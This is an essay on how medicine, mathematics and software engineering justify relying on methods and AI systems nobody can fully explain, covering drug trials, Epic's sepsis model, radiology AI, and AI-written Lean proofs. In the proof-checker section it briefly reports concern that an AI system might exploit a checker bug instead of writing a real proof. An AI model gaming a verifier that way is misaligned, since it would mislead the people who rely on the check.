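Psychiatrists have treated bipolar disorder with lithium for more than half a century without agreeing on how it works. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade came to lithium in the late 1940s while testing a mistaken theory that a toxin in patients' urine caused mania. As part of this work he injected guinea pigs with lithium salts, and they became placid, possibly because the lithium was poisoning them. Cade then gave lithium to ten patients with mania and reported in 1949 that they had improved. Researchers have since proposed several mechanisms, mostly involving enzymes inside nerve cells, but haven't settled which matters.

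The evidence that lithium works is much better. In *Prophylactic Lithium* (1970), Baastrup, Poulsen and colleagues took 84 patients already on lithium and secretly switched some, chosen at random, to a placebo. Within five months, 21 of the 39 patients on the placebo had relapsed, and none of the 45 who stayed on lithium had.

Assigning patients at random lets such a trial test a drug without a theory of how it works. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has thought of, so any later difference between them must come from the drug or from chance. Statisticians can then calculate how often chance would produce a difference that large.

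American law came to depend on trials of this kind after 1962. Until then, a manufacturer had to show only that a new drug was safe. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that a drug was effective. The amendments didn't require anyone to explain how a drug worked. They didn't mention randomisation either, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came to expect it for most new drugs.

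The FDA also had to apply the new standard to drugs already on sale. By 1984 it had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of the ineffective ones for years and presumably thought they helped, since most patients get better from most illnesses anyway. A drug's track record is therefore weak evidence that it works when nobody knows how patients would have done without it.

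### The CAST trial

In the 1980s cardiologists had good reason to think that suppressing extra beats from the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, would save the lives of heart attack survivors. Survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly than other survivors. Sudden death usually follows a chaotic rhythm in the ventricles, and an extra beat can start one. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed extra beats very well, so doctors prescribed them widely, and some thought it would be unethical to give survivors with frequent extra beats a placebo.

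The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats reduce deaths. Its investigators first gave patients the drugs and kept only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, so the treatment appeared to be working in everyone they went on to study. They then randomly assigned these patients to stay on a drug or take a placebo. They were so confident in the drugs that they originally planned to test only whether the drugs reduced deaths, not whether they increased them.

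Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, reported the deaths over an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3 percent on the drugs and 3.5 percent on the placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators had stopped this part of the trial early, in April 1989. The drugs probably caused the extra deaths by slowing electrical signals in the heart, which in damaged muscle can set off the rhythms the drugs were supposed to prevent.

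An ordinary doctor treating 20 such patients could hardly have noticed the harm. There would have been one more death than expected, among people with bad hearts, while the other patients' heart traces looked better than before. In *Deadly Medicine* (1995), the journalist Thomas Moore estimated that drugs of this type killed about 50,000 Americans. He extrapolated a long way from one trial, but the true number was probably large.

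Before CAST, doctors had test evidence that correctly showed the drugs suppressed extra beats, so the common account of the trial as theory losing to evidence is only partly right. The doctors had measured an outcome that was easy to observe and assumed that survival would improve too. Hospitals later made a similar assumption about software.

### London's case for accuracy

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argued from medicine's experience with drugs that doctors should care more about whether an AI system is accurate than about whether anyone can explain it. Doctors already act without causal knowledge much of the time, and their causal theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible explanation is poor evidence that a treatment works. If an opaque system is more accurate than an explainable one, insisting on the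 explanation means accepting more wrong diagnoses for the sake of an explanation that may be false. London adds that someone must first show the system to be accurate at a particular task, and that doctors should use it only for that task.

A well-known case seems to count against London's argument. In the 1990s researchers built models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a simpler, readable model trained on the same records contained a rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real, because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home. The researchers decided not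 to use the network, since it had probably learned the same rule and perhaps others they couldn't see.

London could answer, correctly, that nobody had tested the network at its actual task. It predicted who would die under the care patients were already getting, while the hospital wanted to know who would be safe with less. A randomised trial would have exposed the difference, but patients with asthma might have died in it. Reading the simpler model revealed the problem without that risk. Explanations seem useful here for finding faults before a trial, even if they can't replace one.

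A diagnostic program's accuracy in one hospital is also weaker evidence of its performance in the next than it would be for a drug. A lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, and human bodies vary within limits, but how well a diagnostic program works depends on how each hospital records its data, which patients it sees and what its doctors do with the output.

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, concede to London that testing can show an opaque model to be accurate and fair. They argue for transparency because doctors can learn from it. They imagine a doctor who plans one treatment while a model recommends another. The doctor sees that the model gave weight to the patient's ethnicity, looks into it, and learns of an associated genetic risk she had overlooked. If she had deferred to an opaque model, she could have given the same treatment, but she would have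 learned nothing to use with the next patient. She also couldn't have spotted the rare case where the model gave weight to ethnicity by mistake.

Lim and colleagues claim only that transparency is one reason among others, which greater accuracy could outweigh. They also exclude explanations that just roughly match what a model does, and concede that a faithful explanation may be impossible for the best models. Their argument therefore clearly applies to a fairly small set of systems.

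It also assumes that doctors who see an explanation will use it well, but the evidence is discouraging. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians written cases with chest X-rays. The clinicians diagnosed 73 percent correctly on their own. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers added heat maps showing which parts of the image had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the small improvement could have been due to chance. Lim and colleagues exclude rough explanations like these heat maps, but they are the kind that hospitals can get.

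### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals often fail to meet London's condition that somebody has tested the system at its task. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerted staff when it was high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

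Hospitals had several reasons for adopting Epic's sepsis model, few of which concerned patients' outcomes. The model ran inside record systems they already had, and Epic didn't charge for it. *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a STAT investigation that found Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million in incentives for adopting its predictive algorithms. Epic replied that the programme was voluntary, and that members had to use a model to predict sepsis but could choose one that wasn't Epic's.

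Epic also supplied an accuracy figure of between 0.76 and 0.83. The figure was the area under the curve (AUC), the usual measure for such models, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. The AUC is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for coin-tossing.

In June 2021 researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 of their own patients. The model's AUC was 0.63. Tech Brew (2021) reported this as the model being correct 63 percent of the time, a common misreading that makes the model sound better than it was. At a typical alert setting, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67 percent.

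About 12 percent of the alerts, 843 in all, were correct. Sepsis occurred in nearly 7 percent of all stays, so a patient with an alert had somewhat less than double the average risk. Many of the 843 patients were already getting treatment. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to respond to 38 alerts to find one such patient.

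The two accuracy figures differ partly because Epic had counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it. One of the researchers, quoted in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, considered that definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so a high score could mean that a doctor already suspected one. University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a later test of this possibility on 77,000 adults. Over the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87 percent of the time. When the researchers used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the figure was 53 percent, barely better than chance.

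The results also varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so Epic's own figure was within the range some hospitals saw. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, which are the hospitals that most need a warning.

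Epic defended the model with results from its customers. Epic (2019) had credited it with helping Lee Health in Florida cut sepsis deaths by 20 percent since 2015, and the company later cited reductions of 22 percent at Prisma Health and 7 percent at Yale. These comparisons can't separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes. Lee Health, for example, also introduced a treatment protocol and a detailed checklist. A hospital that starts looking harder for sepsis will also diagnose milder cases, which by itself lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients.

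A randomized trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland deserves more weight. Staff, including pharmacists, saw the model's warnings for a randomly assigned half of about 600 emergency patients. Patients in the warning group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent slightly more of the next four weeks alive and out of hospital. Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning* carried the company's account of the study soon after the Michigan results. A mediocre model can evidently still help if an alert brings a pharmacist to the bedside. But the trial was small, took place in one emergency department, and appeared after hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model.

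### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital trains it on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, including Michigan's. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. This time the results were in line with Epic's own. The new version remained useful when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

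Most alerts are still false. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60 percent of cases, between 13 and 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with false alerts. The researchers didn't test whether the alerts led to fewer deaths.

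The new version is clearly better, and outside criticism probably helped bring it about. The criticism had much less effect on the hospitals. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original, four years after the Michigan study. STAT reports that others had turned the alerts off. In 2026 the FDA cleared a rival sepsis tool from Bayesian Health, a company that began at Johns Hopkins.

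Hospitals could have checked the original model, so their reliance on it is hard to justify. They already had the scores and the diagnoses, and Michigan's test was mostly a matter of comparing the two. Small hospitals without data analysts had some excuse for trusting Epic's figure and other hospitals' choices, but the large academic centres they were probably copying had little excuse.

### Three radiology departments

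Hospitals usually describe diagnostic software as an aid, with a doctor making the decision. Whether the doctor corrects the software's mistakes depends on how the doctor uses it in practice. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent ten months observing 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital, which they call Urbanside, and recorded more than 1,000 diagnoses. The AI tools gave no reasons for their results. In each department, radiologists made up their own minds before looking at the AI result, and the two disagreed in most of the cases the researchers saw.

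The chest radiologists looking for lung cancer on CT scans questioned the tool's results but still used them. When it circled a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, adjusted the contrast and pulled up older scans. One radiologist rejected one of three unexpected marks and added the other two to the diagnosis. Another recognised two marks as bits of bone that can look like growths. They valued the tool enough that when it failed to load one afternoon, a radiologist put the case aside and phoned a technician.

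The breast radiologists mostly overrode their tool. They read over 100 patients' images a day, at less than three minutes each, and the tool marked many things they had already judged harmless. They glanced at the marks and moved on. "I blow so many things off," one said. They also wouldn't cancel a biopsy just because the tool had failed to mark something that worried them.

Radiologists in the third department estimated children's bone age by matching an X-ray of the hand to the closest image in a book of standards. Their tool entered estimates such as 11 years 8 months in the report, although the book went up in whole years. This precision baffled the radiologists, who wondered which bones the tool had used. They looked at the X-ray and the book again, learned nothing new, and usually kept their first opinion.

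Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that radiologists in the last two departments either ignored the AI or accepted it without much thought. Nearly all their examples are of radiologists ignoring it, so the study is better evidence for that than for uncritical acceptance. The researchers couldn't tell which department was right because they didn't know how the patients fared. If the mammography tool's extra marks were mostly worthless, radiologists with three minutes to spend were sensible to dismiss them quickly.

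The chest department complicates the argument about critical engagement. Its radiologists engaged critically with an opaque tool, without any explanation, because they could check each mark themselves on a CT scan. The bone-age radiologists had only one flat image to look at. An explanation might have helped them, and a method for producing heat maps from that tool existed, but the hospital hadn't installed it. Doctors seem to need an independent way to check a result and the time to do it. As with the bankers that Anthony observed, having people who could question the software did not ensure that they would.

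### Doubtful ground truth

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, by Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, follows 23 managers at the same hospital, most of them practising radiologists, as they decided whether to adopt five AI tools. All five had impressive published figures. A mammography tool had an AUC of 0.93, 0.11 higher than radiologists', and a bone-age tool had 0.989. Unlike most of Epic's customers, the managers tried the tools on their own patients, and they were disappointed by all five. One complained that the tool for outlining brain tumours "takes half the scalp with it".

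To find the reason, the managers asked what the published figures had measured. An AUC compares a tool's answers with a set of correct answers, which developers call the ground truth. For several of the tools, the ground truth was the opinion of a few radiologists. The managers knew how often radiologists disagree, and that no later event shows who was right about bone age. They also learned that in one mammography study, the tool had beaten radiologists who worked without patients' earlier images, a restriction meant to keep the comparison with the software fair. In normal practice, failing to look at those images would count as malpractice.

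A diagnostic tool's accuracy score can be misleading when it measures agreement with experts' labels. Suppose the experts mislabel 10 percent of the test images. A tool that is always right will score only 90 percent, while one that has learned to make exactly the experts' mistakes will score 100 percent despite being wrong on 10 percent of the images.

The managers' own pilots had the same problem, since they too mostly compared the tools with one or two colleagues' opinions. When the two disagreed, the managers could not always tell which was wrong. They accepted the chest X-ray tool because it only moved urgent cases up the queue, so a mistake would do little harm as long as it didn't miss urgent patients. They kept exploring the bone-age and brain-tumour tools partly because the existing methods were so poor; one manager said of measuring tumours that "almost anything would be an improvement".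 They were undecided about the two breast cancer tools, even though biopsies and follow-up can eventually establish whether a patient had cancer.

The managers compared each tool with what they would otherwise do and considered how much harm a mistake would do. That is a better way to decide than comparing AUCs, even if it can seem perverse to go ahead where accuracy is hardest to establish. The claim that anything would be an improvement is weaker, because nobody had measured that either.

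Such disappointment is fairly common elsewhere. In *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, a trainee said before an AI tool was introduced that it would be "almost negligent not to look at it". Once it was in use, trainees complained of false positives and too much output, and one called it "too junior at the moment".

### The MASAI trial

A Swedish trial called MASAI showed that mammography software can do much better than it did at Urbanside. The researchers avoided the problem of ground truth by counting cancers. Between 2021 and 2022, they randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women attending breast screening to one of two procedures. In the standard European procedure, two radiologists read every image. In the other, software scored each image's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. One radiologist read the images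 scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the MASAI trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported that screening with AI found 338 cancers, against 262 without it. The share of healthy women called back was slightly higher with AI, at 1.5 percent against 1.4 percent, and radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings.

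Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good, because some would never have harmed the patient. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which come to light after a clear result and before the next screening. These are the ones that screening missed or that grew quickly, and they tend to be dangerous. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published this result in *The Lancet* in January 2026:

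| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower with AI. Chance could easily explain that difference, since the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. But the trial was designed to show that AI wasn't appreciably worse, and it did, because even 18 percent more is within the preset limit of 20 percent more. A health service short of radiologists could reasonably adopt this procedure on that evidence.

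Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 may be slow-growing cancers that the next screening would have caught anyway, and some may be harmless. Counting the cancers found at the next round will help to distinguish the two. The trial used one company's software in one country with a well-run screening programme, and it was too short to measure deaths from breast cancer.

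Urbanside's breast radiologists used a different product from the one in the Swedish MASAI trial, and it added work to every case without removing any. In Sweden, the software also determined how much attention each image got, so it saved time even when a radiologist disagreed with its marks. MASAI therefore doesn't show that Urbanside's radiologists were wrong to dismiss their tool. Like the MetroHealth trial, it tested the software together with how staff used it, so both results depend on what the staff did with the output.

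### Whether doctors lose their skill

A two-year trial can't show how using diagnostic software for twenty years affects doctors. Every radiologist in the MASAI trial had learned to read mammograms without it. If doctors become worse at reading them, they also become worse at catching the software's errors, and the hospital is less able to read mammograms without it when it fails.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to highlight possible growths. The doctors, all very experienced, still did some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients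 in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without it in the three months after.

The study wasn't a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI, so something else may have contributed to the fall of six percentage points in three months. The centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed or the patients healthier. With the software switched on, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which is also lower than before the centres introduced it. Unless the software made the doctors worse even while they were using it, part of the fall probably wasn't caused by lost skill.

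There is better evidence that software can mislead doctors who still have their skills. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with help from what the radiologists were told was an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82 percent of the time when the system's suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80 percent to 20. Experience protected radiologists to some extent, which is a reason to worry about trainees who learn with the software always on and may never acquire that experience.

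There is still little long-term evidence that radiologists lose skill by relying on AI. *From resistance to reliance*, a study of radiologists' trust in AI, lists deskilling among the concerns about these tools but does not measure it. A hospital could measure it fairly easily by having doctors read a small random share of their cases without the software each month, and comparing their readings with biopsies and later diagnoses over several years. Reading these cases would also keep the doctors in practice.

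## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

Mathematicians can check a proof they don't understand by having a computer verify every step, using a program small enough for people to understand. This tells them more than a hospital learns from testing a diagnostic program, which shows how often the program is right but not whether it is right about the next patient. In November 2026, mathematicians confirmed a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis this way in about a day, although nobody could yet explain how the proof worked.

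### How a proof assistant works

A formal proof includes every step, even those that an ordinary proof leaves out because an expert can fill them in. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes it as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, such as concluding "B" from "A" and "A implies B".

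A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls Lean the most popular one among mathematicians. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, holds definitions and theorems that new proofs can build on. People used to write the code for formal proofs by hand, which could take years, but AI now writes most of it. In September 2026, Lance Fortnow noted on the blog Computational Complexity that Anthropic had just formalised Fermat's Last Theorem and that this had drawn little attention.

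A proof assistant includes many programs that search for proofs and fill in routine steps. These programs don't have to be trustworthy, because a small component called the kernel checks every step they produce against the rules. If an AI system makes a mistake nine million lines into a proof, the kernel rejects it. Similarly, solving a sudoku may take skill or luck, but anyone can check a finished grid, no matter who filled it in. The kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, has only about 400 lines of code.

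A kernel can still contain errors. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, and that people worried an AI system might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner hasn't seen an AI agent try this unless somebody asked it to. The usual precaution is to export the proof and run it through several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to share an error. Breitner went further and wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent, which mathematicians can't prove without assuming something else.

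### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel can't tell whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Suppose somebody wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, such as 11 and 13, and writes:

For every number N, there are primes p and q, both greater than N, that differ by at most 2.

This doesn't require p and q to be different, which is easy to miss. A proof can therefore use any prime above N as both p and q. Euclid showed that such a prime always exists, so the proof is short and correct, and every checker will accept it even though it shows nothing about pairs of different primes.

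The theorem checked by computer is sometimes not the main theorem of the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard warned readers to test AI-written code before relying on it. In a passage quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard wrote that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announced a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

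People can do this part of the job because the statements are short. The Riemann Hypothesis says that every point where a certain function, ζ, equals zero has real part ½, apart from the negative even numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to prove this and a generalisation of it in 17 million lines of Lean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that people need to read only the twenty-odd lines that state the results. They have to read them carefully, because in two of the general statements, changing a "less than" sign to "less than or equal to" would let in zeros that exist and make the statement false.

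The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked both the statement and the proof. Number theorists had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement, dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately checked all 175,187 files and found no errors.

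### The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians took decades to accept proofs that rely on a computer. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring countries match. They considered the smallest map that would need a fifth colour, and showed by hand that it would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries. A computer then showed that if a map containing any of these arrangements needed five colours, some smaller map would too. This is impossible if the first map was the smallest. The calculation took about 1,200 hours, and nobody could check it by reading.

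When Haken's son lectured on the proof of the four-color theorem, listeners over forty doubted the computer's work, and those under forty doubted the hundreds of pages done by hand. MacKenzie's *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), a history of computer proof, relates this kind of disagreement to two ideas of what a proof is. Most mathematicians consider it an argument that persuades other specialists, while the logicians and computer scientists who build proof assistants consider it a series of steps that a machine could check.

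The best-known defence of the first idea is *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), by the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis. They argued that a written proof alone does not make a theorem believable. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem by explaining it to one another, simplifying it and using it in other work, which also exposes errors. In their view, a formal proof that a program is correct is too long and dull for anyone to do this with. They imagined a computer that works for a long time and then prints "VERIFIED", and saw no reason to believe the result.

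The proof of the Kepler conjecture showed that checking by other mathematicians can fail too. Johannes Kepler proposed in 1611 that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74 percent. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 300 pages of text and a very large set of computer calculations. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* reported after about four years that they were 99 percent certain of the proof but could not certify it, because they had run out of energy. The journal still published it in 2005.

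Hales had meanwhile started a project to formalise the whole proof, including the calculations. The project finished in 2014, after more than a decade, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. Georges Gonthier had formalised the four-colour theorem in 2005, and few people now doubt either result.

These projects answer much of De Millo and colleagues' objection. Nobody reads the long formal proof, but people do read the kernel, rewrite it in other programming languages, try to break it and use it to check thousands of other theorems. They also discuss the definitions and statements. The social process that De Millo and colleagues valued continues, but mathematicians now apply it to the checker and the statement. Finding an error in a kernel also helps everyone who uses it, whereas Hales's referees spent four years on one proof. But mathematicians also learned why theorems were true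 by explaining proofs to one another, and a checker doesn't replace that.

### Proofs that nobody has digested

The problem became urgent on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the open question was whether a smooth flow can "blow up", with speeds becoming infinite at some point. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Another model then took 17 hours to formalise the proof in Lean.

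OpenAI also published a 166-page written version. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the result but struggled to learn from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper didn't explain which parts were important and which were routine.

The formal proof doesn't guarantee that the written one is right either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factors are (x + 1)(x − 1)². They asked for the same argument in Lean, and the chatbot returned a valid proof with the correct factors, so the Lean check confirmed the theorem without exposing the mistake. They also found that an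 estimate in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes work needs four extra derivatives in the paper but five in the Lean code. They say OpenAI's paper needs ordinary refereeing, but don't claim that it is wrong. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, but this is a worst-case result, and people can still compare a particular paper with its code.

In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which people can understand, connect with other knowledge and use to make progress. The two used to go together, because nobody could write a huge logical proof without first having the ideas. They conclude that OpenAI produced an answer to the Navier-Stokes problem but not yet a solution.

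Whether the missing understanding matters depends on what people want to do with the theorem. Many results in number theory assume the Riemann Hypothesis. For example, Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if it is true, the number of primes below x differs from a standard estimate by less than √x · ln(x)/(8π) for every x ≥ 2,657. When x is a trillion, the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million in a count of 37.6 billion. Anyone can now rely on that bound without knowing anything about Alpöge's proof.

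Researchers looking for the next theorem are worse off. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned on Mastodon that an AI solution could spoil the Navier-Stokes problem as a source of further advances. Engineers already know how to simulate fluids, so the problem's main value lay in the methods people would invent to solve it. The four-colour theorem suggests that the gap in understanding can last. Cook (2026), in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, points out that everyone accepts the theorem, but nobody has found a proof that shows why four colours are enough.

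The Riemann proof is even harder to read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no written paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein started a guide with the help of AI models. Two days after the announcement, its second draft had 265 pages and still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

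In some cases, people are working out the ideas behind these proofs. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which addresses a central question about how hard it is to find even approximate answers to some problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas studied the proof with several colleagues and an AI model, then explained it in whiteboard talks within weeks. Moshkovitz was already an expert on the conjecture, so people may be able to recover ideas this way only while such experts exist.

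### Why STOC wants videos

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to make authors do some of this work themselves. Its committee writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier for authors to produce papers that solve important problems without understanding what they've written. These authors couldn't answer basic questions at the conference, which exists partly so that researchers can learn from one another.

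For STOC 2027, authors may submit at most five papers each. The papers are public and carry the authors' names. Authors may use AI, but the conference's *Author Video Instructions* require one of them to appear in a 20-to-30-minute video and explain the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. The committee withdraws any paper without a video, and reviewers may reject even a technically strong paper because of a poor talk.

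This is a sensible experiment, since an author explaining a proof aloud will probably notice the parts they can't explain. But a video is a weaker test than a conversation, because an author can rehearse a script without being able to answer questions about it, and the rules allow AI to help organise the talk. Reviewers also don't have to watch the videos. In November STOC listed 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years, and watching 25 minutes for each would take almost 700 hours. Short live interviews about a random sample of papers would be harder to fake.

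### Verified software

The same method can prove that a program always meets its specification, the description of what it should do. Testing isn't enough to establish this for software that has to be as reliable as an airliner's.

In the 1980s British defence researchers designed a microprocessor called VIPER and promoted it as having a proof that the chip matched its specification. *Mechanizing Proof* recounts that a company that had licensed the technology sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, complaining that this claim was misleading because the formal proof did not extend down to the circuits. The company went out of business before a court could rule on what counts as a proof.

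Later projects have been much more thorough. Gerwin Klein and colleagues described one in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). seL4 is the core of an operating system and keeps other programs from interfering with one another. It had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took around 200,000 lines of Isabelle and about 20 person-years of work by a team. Testing had found 16 faults in the code, and the proof found another 144.

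The seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked as described. At first it assumed the same of the compiler, but researchers later removed that assumption. In 2018 the Meltdown attack showed that many processors could leak protected data through tiny differences in timing. The proof was still correct, but its model of the hardware did not cover such leaks.

Two of the earlier failures show where formal proof would and would not help. At Dalmellington, Horizon recorded one pouch of cash four times. The rule that no barcode may be received twice is easy to state formally, and trying to prove that the software obeyed it would have exposed the fault. A proof that MCAS matched its specification would not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes, because the specification itself let one faulty sensor trigger repeated nose-down commands, and the engineers had misjudged how pilots would react.

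Many goals can't be specified formally. A hospital wants a sepsis model to alert staff when an alert would help the patient, but nobody can write that as a formula. Developers could prove that the model meets some substitute, such as never ignoring a high temperature, but that wouldn't prove that it alerts staff when an alert would help. A neural network that recognises runways has the same problem. Engineers can sometimes prove that slightly changing an image won't change the network's answer. But to prove that it recognises runways, they would need a formal definition of which images show one, and they are training a network because they don't have that definition.

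## How institutions justify relying on AI in 2025 and 2026

Few institutions can have their AI systems formally proved correct, so they justify relying on them on a mix of other grounds, including tests, human review, outside audits, the developer's reputation and limits on what the system can do. There is more evidence about banks and software teams than about most other users.

### Why nobody can explain the output

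The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, distinguishes transparency from explainability. A system is transparent if people can get information about it, and explainable if they can understand how it turns inputs into outputs. The board's consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), notes that even with good information, a system's developers and the firms using it may not understand how it produces a specific output.

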